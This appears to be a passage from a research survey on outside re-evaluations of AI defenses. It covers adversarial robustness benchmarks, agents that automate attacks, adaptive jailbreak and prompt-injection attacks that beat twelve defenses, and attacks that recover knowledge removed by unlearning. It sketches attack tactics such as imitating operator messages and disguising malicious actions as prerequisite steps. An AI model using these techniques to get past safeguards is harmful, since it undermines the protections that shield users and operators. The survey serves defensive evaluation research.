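The leaderboard excludes defenses whose gradients are generally zero, defenses with random outputs, and defenses that run an optimization loop before producing an output. These correspond closely to the three forms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018. Random outputs also make the meaning of robust accuracy less clear, since the same image may be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. All three kinds need attacks tailored to each case, which the maintainers consider too slow and too varied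 for a standard test. They accept that the exclusions may bias the ranking, but prefer reliable figures for fewer defenses.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a permitted defense. k-Winners-Take-All, which Tramèr and colleagues also broke by hand, had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4% for one network. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking, so Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it from 30 random starting points instead of one and got 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

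For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack has been hard to improve on. In early 2021, the best known attacks lowered the scores of the top three CIFAR-10 entries by at most 0.06 points more than AutoAttack did. The top CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench has risen slowly, from 65.87% in late 2020 to 73.71% by April 2026, and the entry with the later score came from a 2024 paper. Adversarially trained networks also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 entries classified 93.65% of these pictures correctly on average, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier without adversarial training.

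### Defenses that change at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine of the defenses that RobustBench excludes for their optimization loops. Some of them "purify" each picture before classifying it, by adjusting it step by step to remove an attacker's changes. Others adjust the network itself for each picture. Croce, Gowal and colleagues gave the attacker full white-box access and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without the added mechanism:

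| Defense | Builders' figure | Re-measured | Same network without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable differential-equation layer (SODEF) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Counter-attack on the input | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal by natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
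| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| One-step learned purification | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Purification with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Closed-loop control (smaller changes allowed) | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

The first five defenses in the table were added to networks that were already robust. Four of them made the network slightly worse and one made no difference. Most of these losses are only a point or two, which chance may partly explain, but the claimed gains disappeared. The generative purifier protected a network that had no protection of its own, but at 33.7% it protected much less than plain adversarial training, and it took 176 times as long to classify a picture. The closed-loop result is weaker evidence than the others because the re-evaluators had to train their own version, which kept only 34.5% even under the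 kind of attack the builders used.

Some of the builders had used AutoAttack, but in a way that left it with little effect. They ran it on the underlying network and passed the resulting images to the full defense. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no altered version that fools the network. Since the underlying networks were robust, most of the images that reached the defense were unaltered. SODEF classified 60.9% of images correctly under this procedure. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead passed on the images that came closest to fooling the underlying network, SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

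The anti-adversary defense failed even against an attacker who saw only the final labels. The defense raises the classifier's confidence in whatever label it has chosen, which disrupts attacks that rely on confidence scores but barely changes the labels themselves. A label-only attack with 10,000 queries per picture reduced the network's accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defense.

The most effective attack differed from one defense to another, although every attack used known techniques.

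### How a standard attack becomes a target

AutoAttack computes new pictures for every network from that network's own gradients and scores, but its procedure is public and fixed, so builders can run it on every version of a defense before they publish. Suppose a team tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score. That version may be the most robust, or it may have some quirk that weakens AutoAttack's four attacks. This can easily happen without the team meaning to deceive anyone. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues worried about this from the start and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on the entries.

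The defense MeanSparse shows how this can affect a ranking. It suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features by adding an operation to the network. Its builders added it to the network that scores 73.71%, and the modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. But the modified network scored only 73.10%, slightly below the original, under an attack that replaces the operation with a smooth substitute in the backward pass. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where RobustBench lists 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the tailored attack, compared with 42.66% for the original network.

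*MeanSparse* (2024) includes its own adaptive attack, run on a small network. This attack did more damage than the ordinary one but still left what its builders judged a significant gain. In July 2026, Bunzel still called MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, because *VanillaBench* uses only the AutoAttack column, not the tailored result.

### Automating the adaptation

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) showed that a program could do part of the work. Its tool breaks hand-built attacks into reusable parts and searches for the combination that works best against a given defense. In tests on 24 defenses, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them and did about as well or better on the rest. This directly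 challenges the 2020 claim, because Tramèr and colleagues had mostly recombined known techniques. But people had chosen the tool's parts in advance, and the paper described truly new attacks as beyond full automation.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can carry out the whole attack themselves. An agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image, and has to return altered images that fool the classifier. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark has 51 defenses in their original research code and 24 that were rewritten for a teaching course to be simple and easy to analyze.

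The agent had to work in four steps: run the defense on a picture, make it yield gradients, take one attack step, and then repeat that step many times. The March 2025 version of the benchmark tested several models, and Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported higher scores when they presented it at the ICML conference that year:

| Attacker | Teaching exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
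| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Scores on the exercises poorly predicted how well a model would do on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses.

Much of the difficulty was in preparing the defenses for attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, took a useful first step against 13 and broke 11. When a defense's masked gradients sent the attack in a useless direction, the agent never found a remedy, even though Athalye and colleagues had published several in 2018. Giving an agent the paper that had already broken a defense did not significantly help. This evidence suggests that Tramèr and colleagues were still largely right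 in March 2025 about the part of the work that takes judgment.

The 37% is hard to interpret as a share of breakable defenses. Some defenses in the benchmark may be sound enough that no attack could meet the benchmark's standard. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network got 87.14% of unaltered pictures right and 44.04% under AutoAttack. That is just over half its original accuracy, so AutoAttack would have failed by this measure. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that they may have run some defenses with poor settings, so an agent's success does not prove that the published defense is broken. The models in the table are also well over a year old, so these scores are a weak guide to what current agents can do.

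### Agents that design attacks

In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents tried to invent better attack methods as well as apply old ones. They received a library of existing attacks, the results of those attacks and a program that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget, then repeatedly rewrote and tested the attacks. With white-box access to GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model for screening content, their best method succeeded on up to 80% of harmful requests not used during development, all concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Existing methods succeeded on at most 50%.

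In a separate experiment, the agents developed attack methods on three unrelated models, using an artificial task in which the attack had to make a model produce randomly chosen output. These methods also worked as prompt injections against a large version of Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads. This is stronger evidence of general improvement than the 80% figure, because the agents had not tuned these methods to Meta SecAlign.

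*AutoRISE* (2026) also lets an agent rewrite its attack program. This agent did better than one that could choose from a library of techniques, which did better than one that could only adjust settings. The rewriting agent's strategies worked across five families of language models at a cost below 120, presumably in dollars. The comparison of the three agents used only one target, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so it does not show whether the advantage would hold against stronger defenses.

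Both papers report results for tools tested by their own developers, who have reasons to make their attacks look good. Even so, these results and the 2021 search tool show that "cannot be automated" is too strong as a general statement. They do not yet show that an agent can take an unfamiliar published defense, find the flaw in its builders' argument and produce a figure that the builders accept, as Tramèr and colleagues did thirteen times.

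### Whether independent checking could become routine

RobustBench has already made independent testing routine for adversarially trained image classifiers. For new kinds of defense, computing cost is no longer the main obstacle to such testing. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in early 2025, and Carlini estimated that a typical break by hand took a few hours of expert time.

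Getting a defense to run is often the harder part. Carlini, Rando and colleagues identified 211 papers that proposed suitably varied defenses and included code. They could run the code from only 46. Most of the rest still failed after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Agents may learn to make such repairs, but in the March 2025 tests no model broke any of the 16 defenses built on an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The models kept calling functions that the old version does not have. Builders could remove much of this obstacle by publishing working code and trained networks.

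Outsiders attacking a closed product have no weights to give an agent and may have to search for a long time using only queries. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) put the cost of a reliable jailbreak at $24 to more than $14,000, depending on the model and the type of misuse.

When an agent attacks an image classifier, its successes are easy to check because anyone can confirm that the altered pictures stay within the limit and count the wrong labels. Checking attacks on a language model requires a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. *AutoRISE* uses closed models as judges, and their behavior may change when the companies update them.

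A failed automated attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose half of all new defenses are unsound, and an agent breaks 40% of the unsound ones and none of the sound ones. Out of 100 defenses, it breaks 20 and leaves 80, of which 30 are unsound. Surviving the agent therefore lowers the chance that a defense is unsound only from 50% to about 38%. Such an agent would be useful for filtering out obvious failures, but experts would still have to attack the survivors by hand. Builders could also run the agent before publishing to catch crude mistakes early, but readers would then learn very little from a later run.

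## Re-evaluations of jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses

Since 2024, outsiders have broken many defenses meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues released the largest of these re-evaluations, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve defenses of several kinds. Most of the builders had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr's group raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. None of the twelve kept its claimed robustness, whereas two of the nine image-classifier defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018 did.

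### The attack loop and its four versions

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores each by how the defended model responds, selects the most promising, and updates the method or the stock of candidates. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways, which differ mainly in how they produce the candidates.

The gradient attack needs white-box access because it uses the model's weights to estimate which replacement words would make a harmful answer more likely. The standard version, GCG, sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a short suffix for one request. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defense because gradients don't reliably show which changes to a text will work.

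In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes a candidate attack, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. The attack runs 32 sessions for each test item and adjusts the attacking model's weights toward the candidates that scored well. Nasr and colleagues used an attacking model with no safety training and gave it the methods section of each defense's paper. The scores relied on the probabilities the defended model assigned to particular words, which many commercial services do not reveal.

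The search attack uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, without changing its weights. In each round, the model reads a selection of earlier candidates with their results and writes eight new ones. Another model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone would not show whether the search is making progress. The program also keeps candidates of different lengths and styles so that the search does not narrow to one idea too early. The search stops after 800 queries to the defended system.

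In the fourth version, people do the work, writing an attack, watching what happens and revising it.

The automated search mostly found familiar tricks, such as encoding the text, switching languages or imitating a system log, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them. As in the 2020 attacks on image classifiers, known techniques worked once someone adapted them to the defense.

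### Results for the twelve defenses

Eight of the twelve defenses were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent uses tools to handle messages, travel bookings and files, some of which contain planted instructions. AgentDojo includes a fixed attack that uses a standard wording for those instructions, and its results serve as a baseline for the adaptive result. In the table, the underlying model for these tests is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. The other four defenses were tested in other ways and have no comparable baseline.

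| Defense | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | other test | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | other test | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | other test | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
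| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | other test | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

The prompt-based defenses add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts with special symbols, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds a passage optimized to prevent harmful answers. Attackers got around sandwiching by presenting the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could fulfill the user's request. Repeating the request does not prevent this, because the agent takes the malicious action as part of carrying out that request.

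StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of planted instructions, and Circuit Breakers trains it against jailbreaks. Most successful attacks on these defenses imitated messages from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare the defenses' failure with that of early adversarial training for image classifiers. That training also used attacks prepared in advance, whereas the version by Mądry and colleagues did not.

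The four filters are separate classifiers that inspect text and block what looks like an attack. The attacks that got past them often looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter that blocked them would also block many real notes.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on information the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of attack. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack let the model repeat the key but redefined the terms of the user's task, so that a model asked to judge the mood of a text classified it as spam or normal instead.

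MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the outside material must have caused them. With Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without using any information about MELON's design, because some of its candidates happened to work only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues told the attacking model how MELON works, it soon wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarizing, and success rose to 95%, so keeping the design secret had protected fewer than one case in five.

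### Comparison with an undefended model

A 90% attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rate when the defense is absent. The AgentDojo results are more informative than the headline figures because Nasr and colleagues also ran the same attack on the same models with no added defense. The attack succeeded every time against both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3.

Meta SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3. The retraining cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive attack's only from 100% to 96%, though it raised the median number of queries before the adaptive attack's first success from 14 to 37.

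Results for GPT-5 Mini, a small 2025 model from OpenAI, show how misleading the fixed attack can be. The fixed attack never succeeded against the undefended model, but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. Testing a defense on GPT-5 Mini with only the fixed attack would therefore have given a 0% attack success rate even if the defense did nothing. Undefended GPT-5 Mini also resisted the search attack better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with any defense except PIGuard, so the choice of model mattered more than most of the defenses.

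PIGuard was the only defense that clearly helped on all four models, lowering the attack's success by 26 to 39 percentage points. Model Armor lowered it by 10 to 19. Spotlighting made a large difference on GPT-5 Mini, from 75% to 47%, and almost none elsewhere. But PIGuard also stopped the agent from doing much of its ordinary work, as these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show:

| Added defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Median queries to first success |
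|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 46 |

The medians exclude the cases that the attack never solved, so they understate PIGuard's effect. Even so, an operator would give up almost half of the agent's usefulness for a filter that an adaptive attacker still beats 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their modest protection if tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

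Filters may still be worth having against people who copy an attack from the internet, as Nasr and colleagues accept, but this argument supports some products much better than others. The fixed attack gives a rough idea of how much protection to expect. It succeeded on 30% of cases against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard and MELON reduced that rate to zero, and Protect AI halved it. PromptGuard and Model Armor reduced it only to 26% and 28%, and chance could explain drops that small in a test of 80 cases.

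Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking all twelve defenses by their adaptive success rates, because they used each builder's own test where they could. RPO's 98% is for harmful requests from a user, StruQ's 100% is for making a model print a chosen phrase, and Data Sentinel's figure measures accuracy on a substituted task. Only the AgentDojo results can be compared fairly, and even there the figures for Protect AI leave out some attack goals that the filter made impossible by deleting the data the attacker wanted.

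### People against automated search

To test human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Each challenge combined an ordinary AgentDojo task with a harmful action. Participants wrote text the agent would encounter and could watch its reasoning and tool calls as it worked. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged participants to keep experimenting after their first success.

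The contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defense. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favors the human contestants because it treats hundreds of them as a single attacker, while the search had one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues think more runs would have helped the search considerably. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. Together, the contestants did much better than the search or any of these three, which matters for a public product that anyone can attack.

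The detailed results seem to conflict with the claim that people beat every challenge. For GPT-5 with the Protect AI filter, the listed success rate is 0.0% at both settings. The listed rates appear to use a stricter rule, which also requires the agent to finish the user's own task, and they divide successes by all submissions. The stricter rule or rounding may explain the zeros.

The share of submissions that worked is also a rough measure of how hard each defense was to beat. It fell for five of six models with MELON, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%, but rose for five of six with PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the rise more likely reflects who attempted which challenge and how much practice they had. Those differences could also explain the fall with MELON, which is therefore at best weak evidence that MELON made attacks harder.

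### What the attacker could spend and see

Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker generous computing power, but the search attack's high success rates mostly do not depend on it. Across all combinations of model and defense, the median successful attack took between 13 and 110 queries, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. Each query also required calls to the models that wrote and graded the candidates, but a small team could manage this. The reinforcement-learning attack needs more computing power because it involves training a language model. It produced the results for Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel and the highest figure for RPO, so those four results are weaker evidence about what attackers with little money can do.

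A more serious concern is that the search program saw how the defended agent responded to every attempt and, for the filters, how confident the filter was. Someone who hides instructions in an email to a stranger normally sees neither, and can only guess what the stranger will ask the agent to do. They would have to develop the attack on a similar system and hope it also works on the real one.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) offer some evidence on both the value of feedback and the chance that a practiced attack carries over. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another, and themselves, in 21 scenarios. In one, an agent that handles paper reviews must not accept a forged change to a reviewer's score. The attacking model had up to 15 attempts and remembered all of them, while the defending model started fresh each time. Depending on the defending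 model, the success rate was 0% to 1% on the first attempt and 7.9% to 16.8% over 15 attempts, and it was still rising when the attempts ran out. The range in the ICML conference abstract is slightly higher, at 8.3% to 19.0%.

More attempts raise the odds of success even without learning. To separate the effect of learning from that of repetition, Jain and colleagues withheld the record of earlier attempts from the attacker in three of the scenarios. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with the record and none without it, though it still had 15 attempts in each. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the attacker's success depends mostly on feedback.

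They also replayed 62 successful series of attacks without changes. The replays worked 67.2% of the time against the model on which they had originally succeeded, and 11.8% of the time against the other two models. An attacker therefore keeps much of the advantage by practicing on the same model but loses most of it by practicing on a different one. The low success rate on other models also helps explain why attack lists collected on older models succeed so rarely on new ones.

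These success rates are far below those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacking models had 15 attempts instead of 800 and may have refused to write some attacks, and the scenarios were different. But the defending model had no memory of the conversation, which helped the attacker. In a separate test, giving it that memory cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%.

One result in the benchmark is more favorable to prompt-based defenses. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it. In the six scenarios they chose, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270, even though the attacker could adapt to the new paragraph. Forged review scores had succeeded in 13 of 45 contests and now succeeded in none, while attempts to extract a secret password succeeded in 18 of 45 both before and after.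 A well-chosen instruction may therefore block one kind of deception without stopping another, though 15 attempts are a much weaker test than Nasr's search.

### Attacks that use the model's internals

Other re-evaluations gave the attacker full white-box access, mostly to small open models. Their results are harder to apply to commercial products, but they show more clearly why a defense builder's own test went wrong.

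Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defenses above, trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the defense and tested it with a white-box attack on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts text. An attacker who can set these numbers directly can adjust them gradually, like pixels in an image, without finding real words that produce them. The paper reported that the attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on one model and 9.6% on the other.

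Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both attack success rates to 100% with three simple changes. They replaced an optimizer that was very sensitive to its step size and started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters, which brought the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. They then collected 20 answers during each attack, any of which could count as a success. The earlier search had got stuck, which made the model look robust, as gradient masking does with image classifiers.

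Circuit Breakers' developers had tested embedding attacks themselves, so the new result contradicts their claim within its own threat model. The result is weaker evidence of danger to users. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks unrealistically strong for closed models, whose users can send only text, and the same attack succeeded every time on three models without the defense. Nasr and colleagues later answered most of this objection by also reaching a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, using only text.

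Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses on two small open models acting as agents. They used gradients to build a string of characters that, placed beside the planted instruction, made the agent call the attacker's tool. If the defense included a detector, the string also had to get past it, so the attack minimized

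$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{detect}}.$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ falls as the agent becomes more likely to make the call, $L_{\text{detect}}$ falls as the detector becomes more likely to let the text through, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner combined the two aims in much the same way against image detectors in 2017. One detector that had caught 61% of the plain planted instructions caught 1% of the new attacks on one agent and 10% on the other. The new attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense, on every agent it was tested with.

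They compared two versions of the attack against an agent with a filter for unnatural text. A string optimized against the agent without the filter succeeded 24% of the time, while a string optimized with the filter in place succeeded 76% of the time. Optimizing against an undefended agent is a natural first step for builders. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers began this way with Gemini 2.0, though they labeled the test non-adaptive. A builder who stopped there could believe that a filter blocks about three quarters of optimized attacks, when it blocks only about one quarter of those optimized with the filter in place.

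Zhan and colleagues used only 100 test cases and did not measure how the defenses affected ordinary work or how well several defenses would work together. Their headline figure of over 50% also combines the string's effect on the defenses with its effect on the model. The Llama agent obeyed only 9% of the plain planted instructions even when undefended, so part of the rise came from the string making the model more likely to obey, with or without a defense.

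JBShield, a more recent defense, looks for two signals in a model's internal state, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported a 0% attack success rate on a small Llama 3 model, even for attacks aimed at the two signals. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noted that an attacker has to suppress only one signal. Their gradient attack pushed the harmful-content signal below its threshold and left the other fully active. In their main tests, up to 53.4% of attacks got past the detector and produced a harmful answer. Up to 30.7% still worked when JBShield's second component, which adjusts the model's internal state, was also running.

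These percentages leave out requests for which the combined attack never produced a candidate. In the best case it produced 88 candidates for 100 requests, so 53.4% means 47 successes. A simpler attack that suppressed only the harmful-content signal succeeded with half of its 94 candidates, which is also 47. Against the detector, the combined attack therefore succeeded on no more requests than the simpler one, although Derya and Sunar present it as stronger. The detector was still clearly broken, since 47 successes in 100 requests is far above the claimed zero.

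### Responses and replacements

The Circuit Breakers team published its code and trained models, and Schwinn and Geisler thank the team for helping with their re-evaluation. Derya and Sunar had less to work with because the JBShield team had not described its adaptive attack in detail or released code for it.

A later defense by some of the same developers is not necessarily an improvement. Two of StruQ's four developers also worked on Meta SecAlign, which came out before *The Attacker Moves Second* and failed in that study.

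Derya and Sunar, who attacked JBShield, also proposed a replacement. It compares the model's internal state at three layers and five positions in the text with what is normal for ordinary prompts and for openly harmful ones. They report that their best adaptive attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps as their attack on JBShield. Like the JBShield results they refuted, this figure comes from the defense's own developers, so the replacement needs independent testing too. They stopped each attack after 600 steps, and the average attempt used more than 500, so an attacker who allowed more steps might succeed more often. The replacement also caught only 58% of jailbreaks from a tool that rewrites requests in natural prose, compared with 77% for JBShield.

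### Designs that restrict the agent

All these defenses try to make a model resist an attack or recognize one in time. A different approach is to limit what a deceived agent can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, is one of several designs that plan before acting. The system decides which tools to use from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside material. If a user asks for a summary of today's email, the system plans to open the messages and write the summary. A message that tells the agent to forward the user's files can't add that step, because the plan is already fixed.

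Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and two similar designs out of their tests because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. In those scenarios the designs do withstand adaptive attacks, since better wording doesn't help the attacker, however many attempts and however much feedback they get. But this conclusion is inferred from how the designs work, and nobody in the study tried to break one. Five of the study's fourteen authors had also helped write the CaMeL paper, which is a good reason for others to try.

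Nasr and colleagues say that designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside material suit a limited range of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. If a user tells an agent to work through the to-do list in a shared document, the agent cannot plan the steps before reading the document. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing the designs on tasks like this, where outside material has to influence what the agent does. A fixed plan also does not, on its own, prevent planted text from corrupting a step in the plan, for instance by putting a false statement into an email summary.

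Meta has turned the same idea into a guideline, the Agents Rule of Two. It advises developers to give an agent no more than two of three properties: reading untrustworthy material, having access to private data, and being able to change things or send information out. The programmer Simon Willison endorses the rule in *New prompt injection papers*, arguing that attempts to block or filter prompt injections have not proved reliable. The rule limits the damage an injection can do but does not prevent injections. An agent that reads web pages and private files but cannot send anything will not leak the files, but a planted instruction can still make it give its user a wrong answer.

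## Re-evaluations of unlearning, watermarking and tamper-resistance claims

Most of the defenses in the previous sections protect a running system, which its operator can patch after a successful attack. Other defenses are built into things that people release, such as the weights of an open model, a model's text and images, or an artist's own work. An attacker can keep a copy and work on it for years, and the builders cannot improve the defense in that copy. Outsiders have re-evaluated three main kinds of claim about such defenses.

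Unlearning is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as facts useful for making biological weapons. A claim that unlearning worked is false if an attacker can recover the knowledge without teaching it to the model again.

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a model's output that a detector can recognize. To refute a claim that the watermark can't be removed, an attacker has to erase the signal while leaving the text or picture about as good as before. Refuting a claim that it can't be forged requires making the detector find the signal in something the model did not produce.

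Tamper resistance means that people who download a model's weights cannot easily retrain it for misuse. To refute a claim of tamper resistance, an attacker has to restore the harmful ability within the claim's stated limits on method and effort, and the retrained model has to remain capable enough to be useful.

### Hidden and removed knowledge

A leading unlearning method from 2024, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains a model so that text on a dangerous topic pushes its internal activity toward random noise. The original evaluation used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

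Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Before unlearning, the model answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly. They also tested a second unlearning method, NPO, and a copy of the model that had only learned to refuse dangerous questions. Refusal training is known to hide knowledge without removing it, so if unlearning removes knowledge, attacks should recover much less from the unlearned models. All the attacks needed white-box access. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly:

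| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Retraining on 10 texts unrelated to the dangerous topics | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Retraining on 5 texts about the dangerous topics | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Suppressing certain patterns of internal activity | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting 1% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimized passage before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

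Ten unrelated texts cannot teach a model the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Every attack in the table recovered it more easily after RMU than after refusal training. NPO was mostly more resistant, but it also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 58.1% to 52.1%.

RMU's developers had reported that the gradient attack GCG failed against it. Łucki and colleagues explain that RMU's noise disrupts GCG's search, much as masked gradients disrupt attacks on image classifiers. They changed GCG to search for a passage that keeps the model from recognizing the topic, so that the noise never starts. One passage, optimized on six questions, worked across the test.

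Most of these results do not contradict what RMU's developers claimed. They claimed robustness only against black-box attackers, and had themselves reported that retraining on the removed material undoes the method. The optimized passage comes closest to contradicting them, because they had listed GCG among the attacks that failed. The recovered scores also overstate what an attacker would gain. Łucki and colleagues counted whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, even if it could no longer write a sensible sentence. With some of the optimized passages, the model conversed normally again, but its answers were often wrong.

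Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a more general test. They start from an exact definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after ordinary training and $U$ the unlearning process. Unlearning has removed the fact only if

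$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other. In other words, the final weights would look no different if the true answer had been 1949.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that give no clue to one another, apply unlearning to all of them and divide them into two groups. The attacker retrains the model on 628 of the facts and then tests it on the other 157. Since the 628 facts do not help anyone guess the 157, any knowledge that returns must have been there all along. They report

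$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies measured on the 157 facts.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. A model that knows nothing would still have a recovery rate above zero, because it can guess. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, for example, guessing will score about 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. Even so, 88% is much closer to full retention than to full removal.

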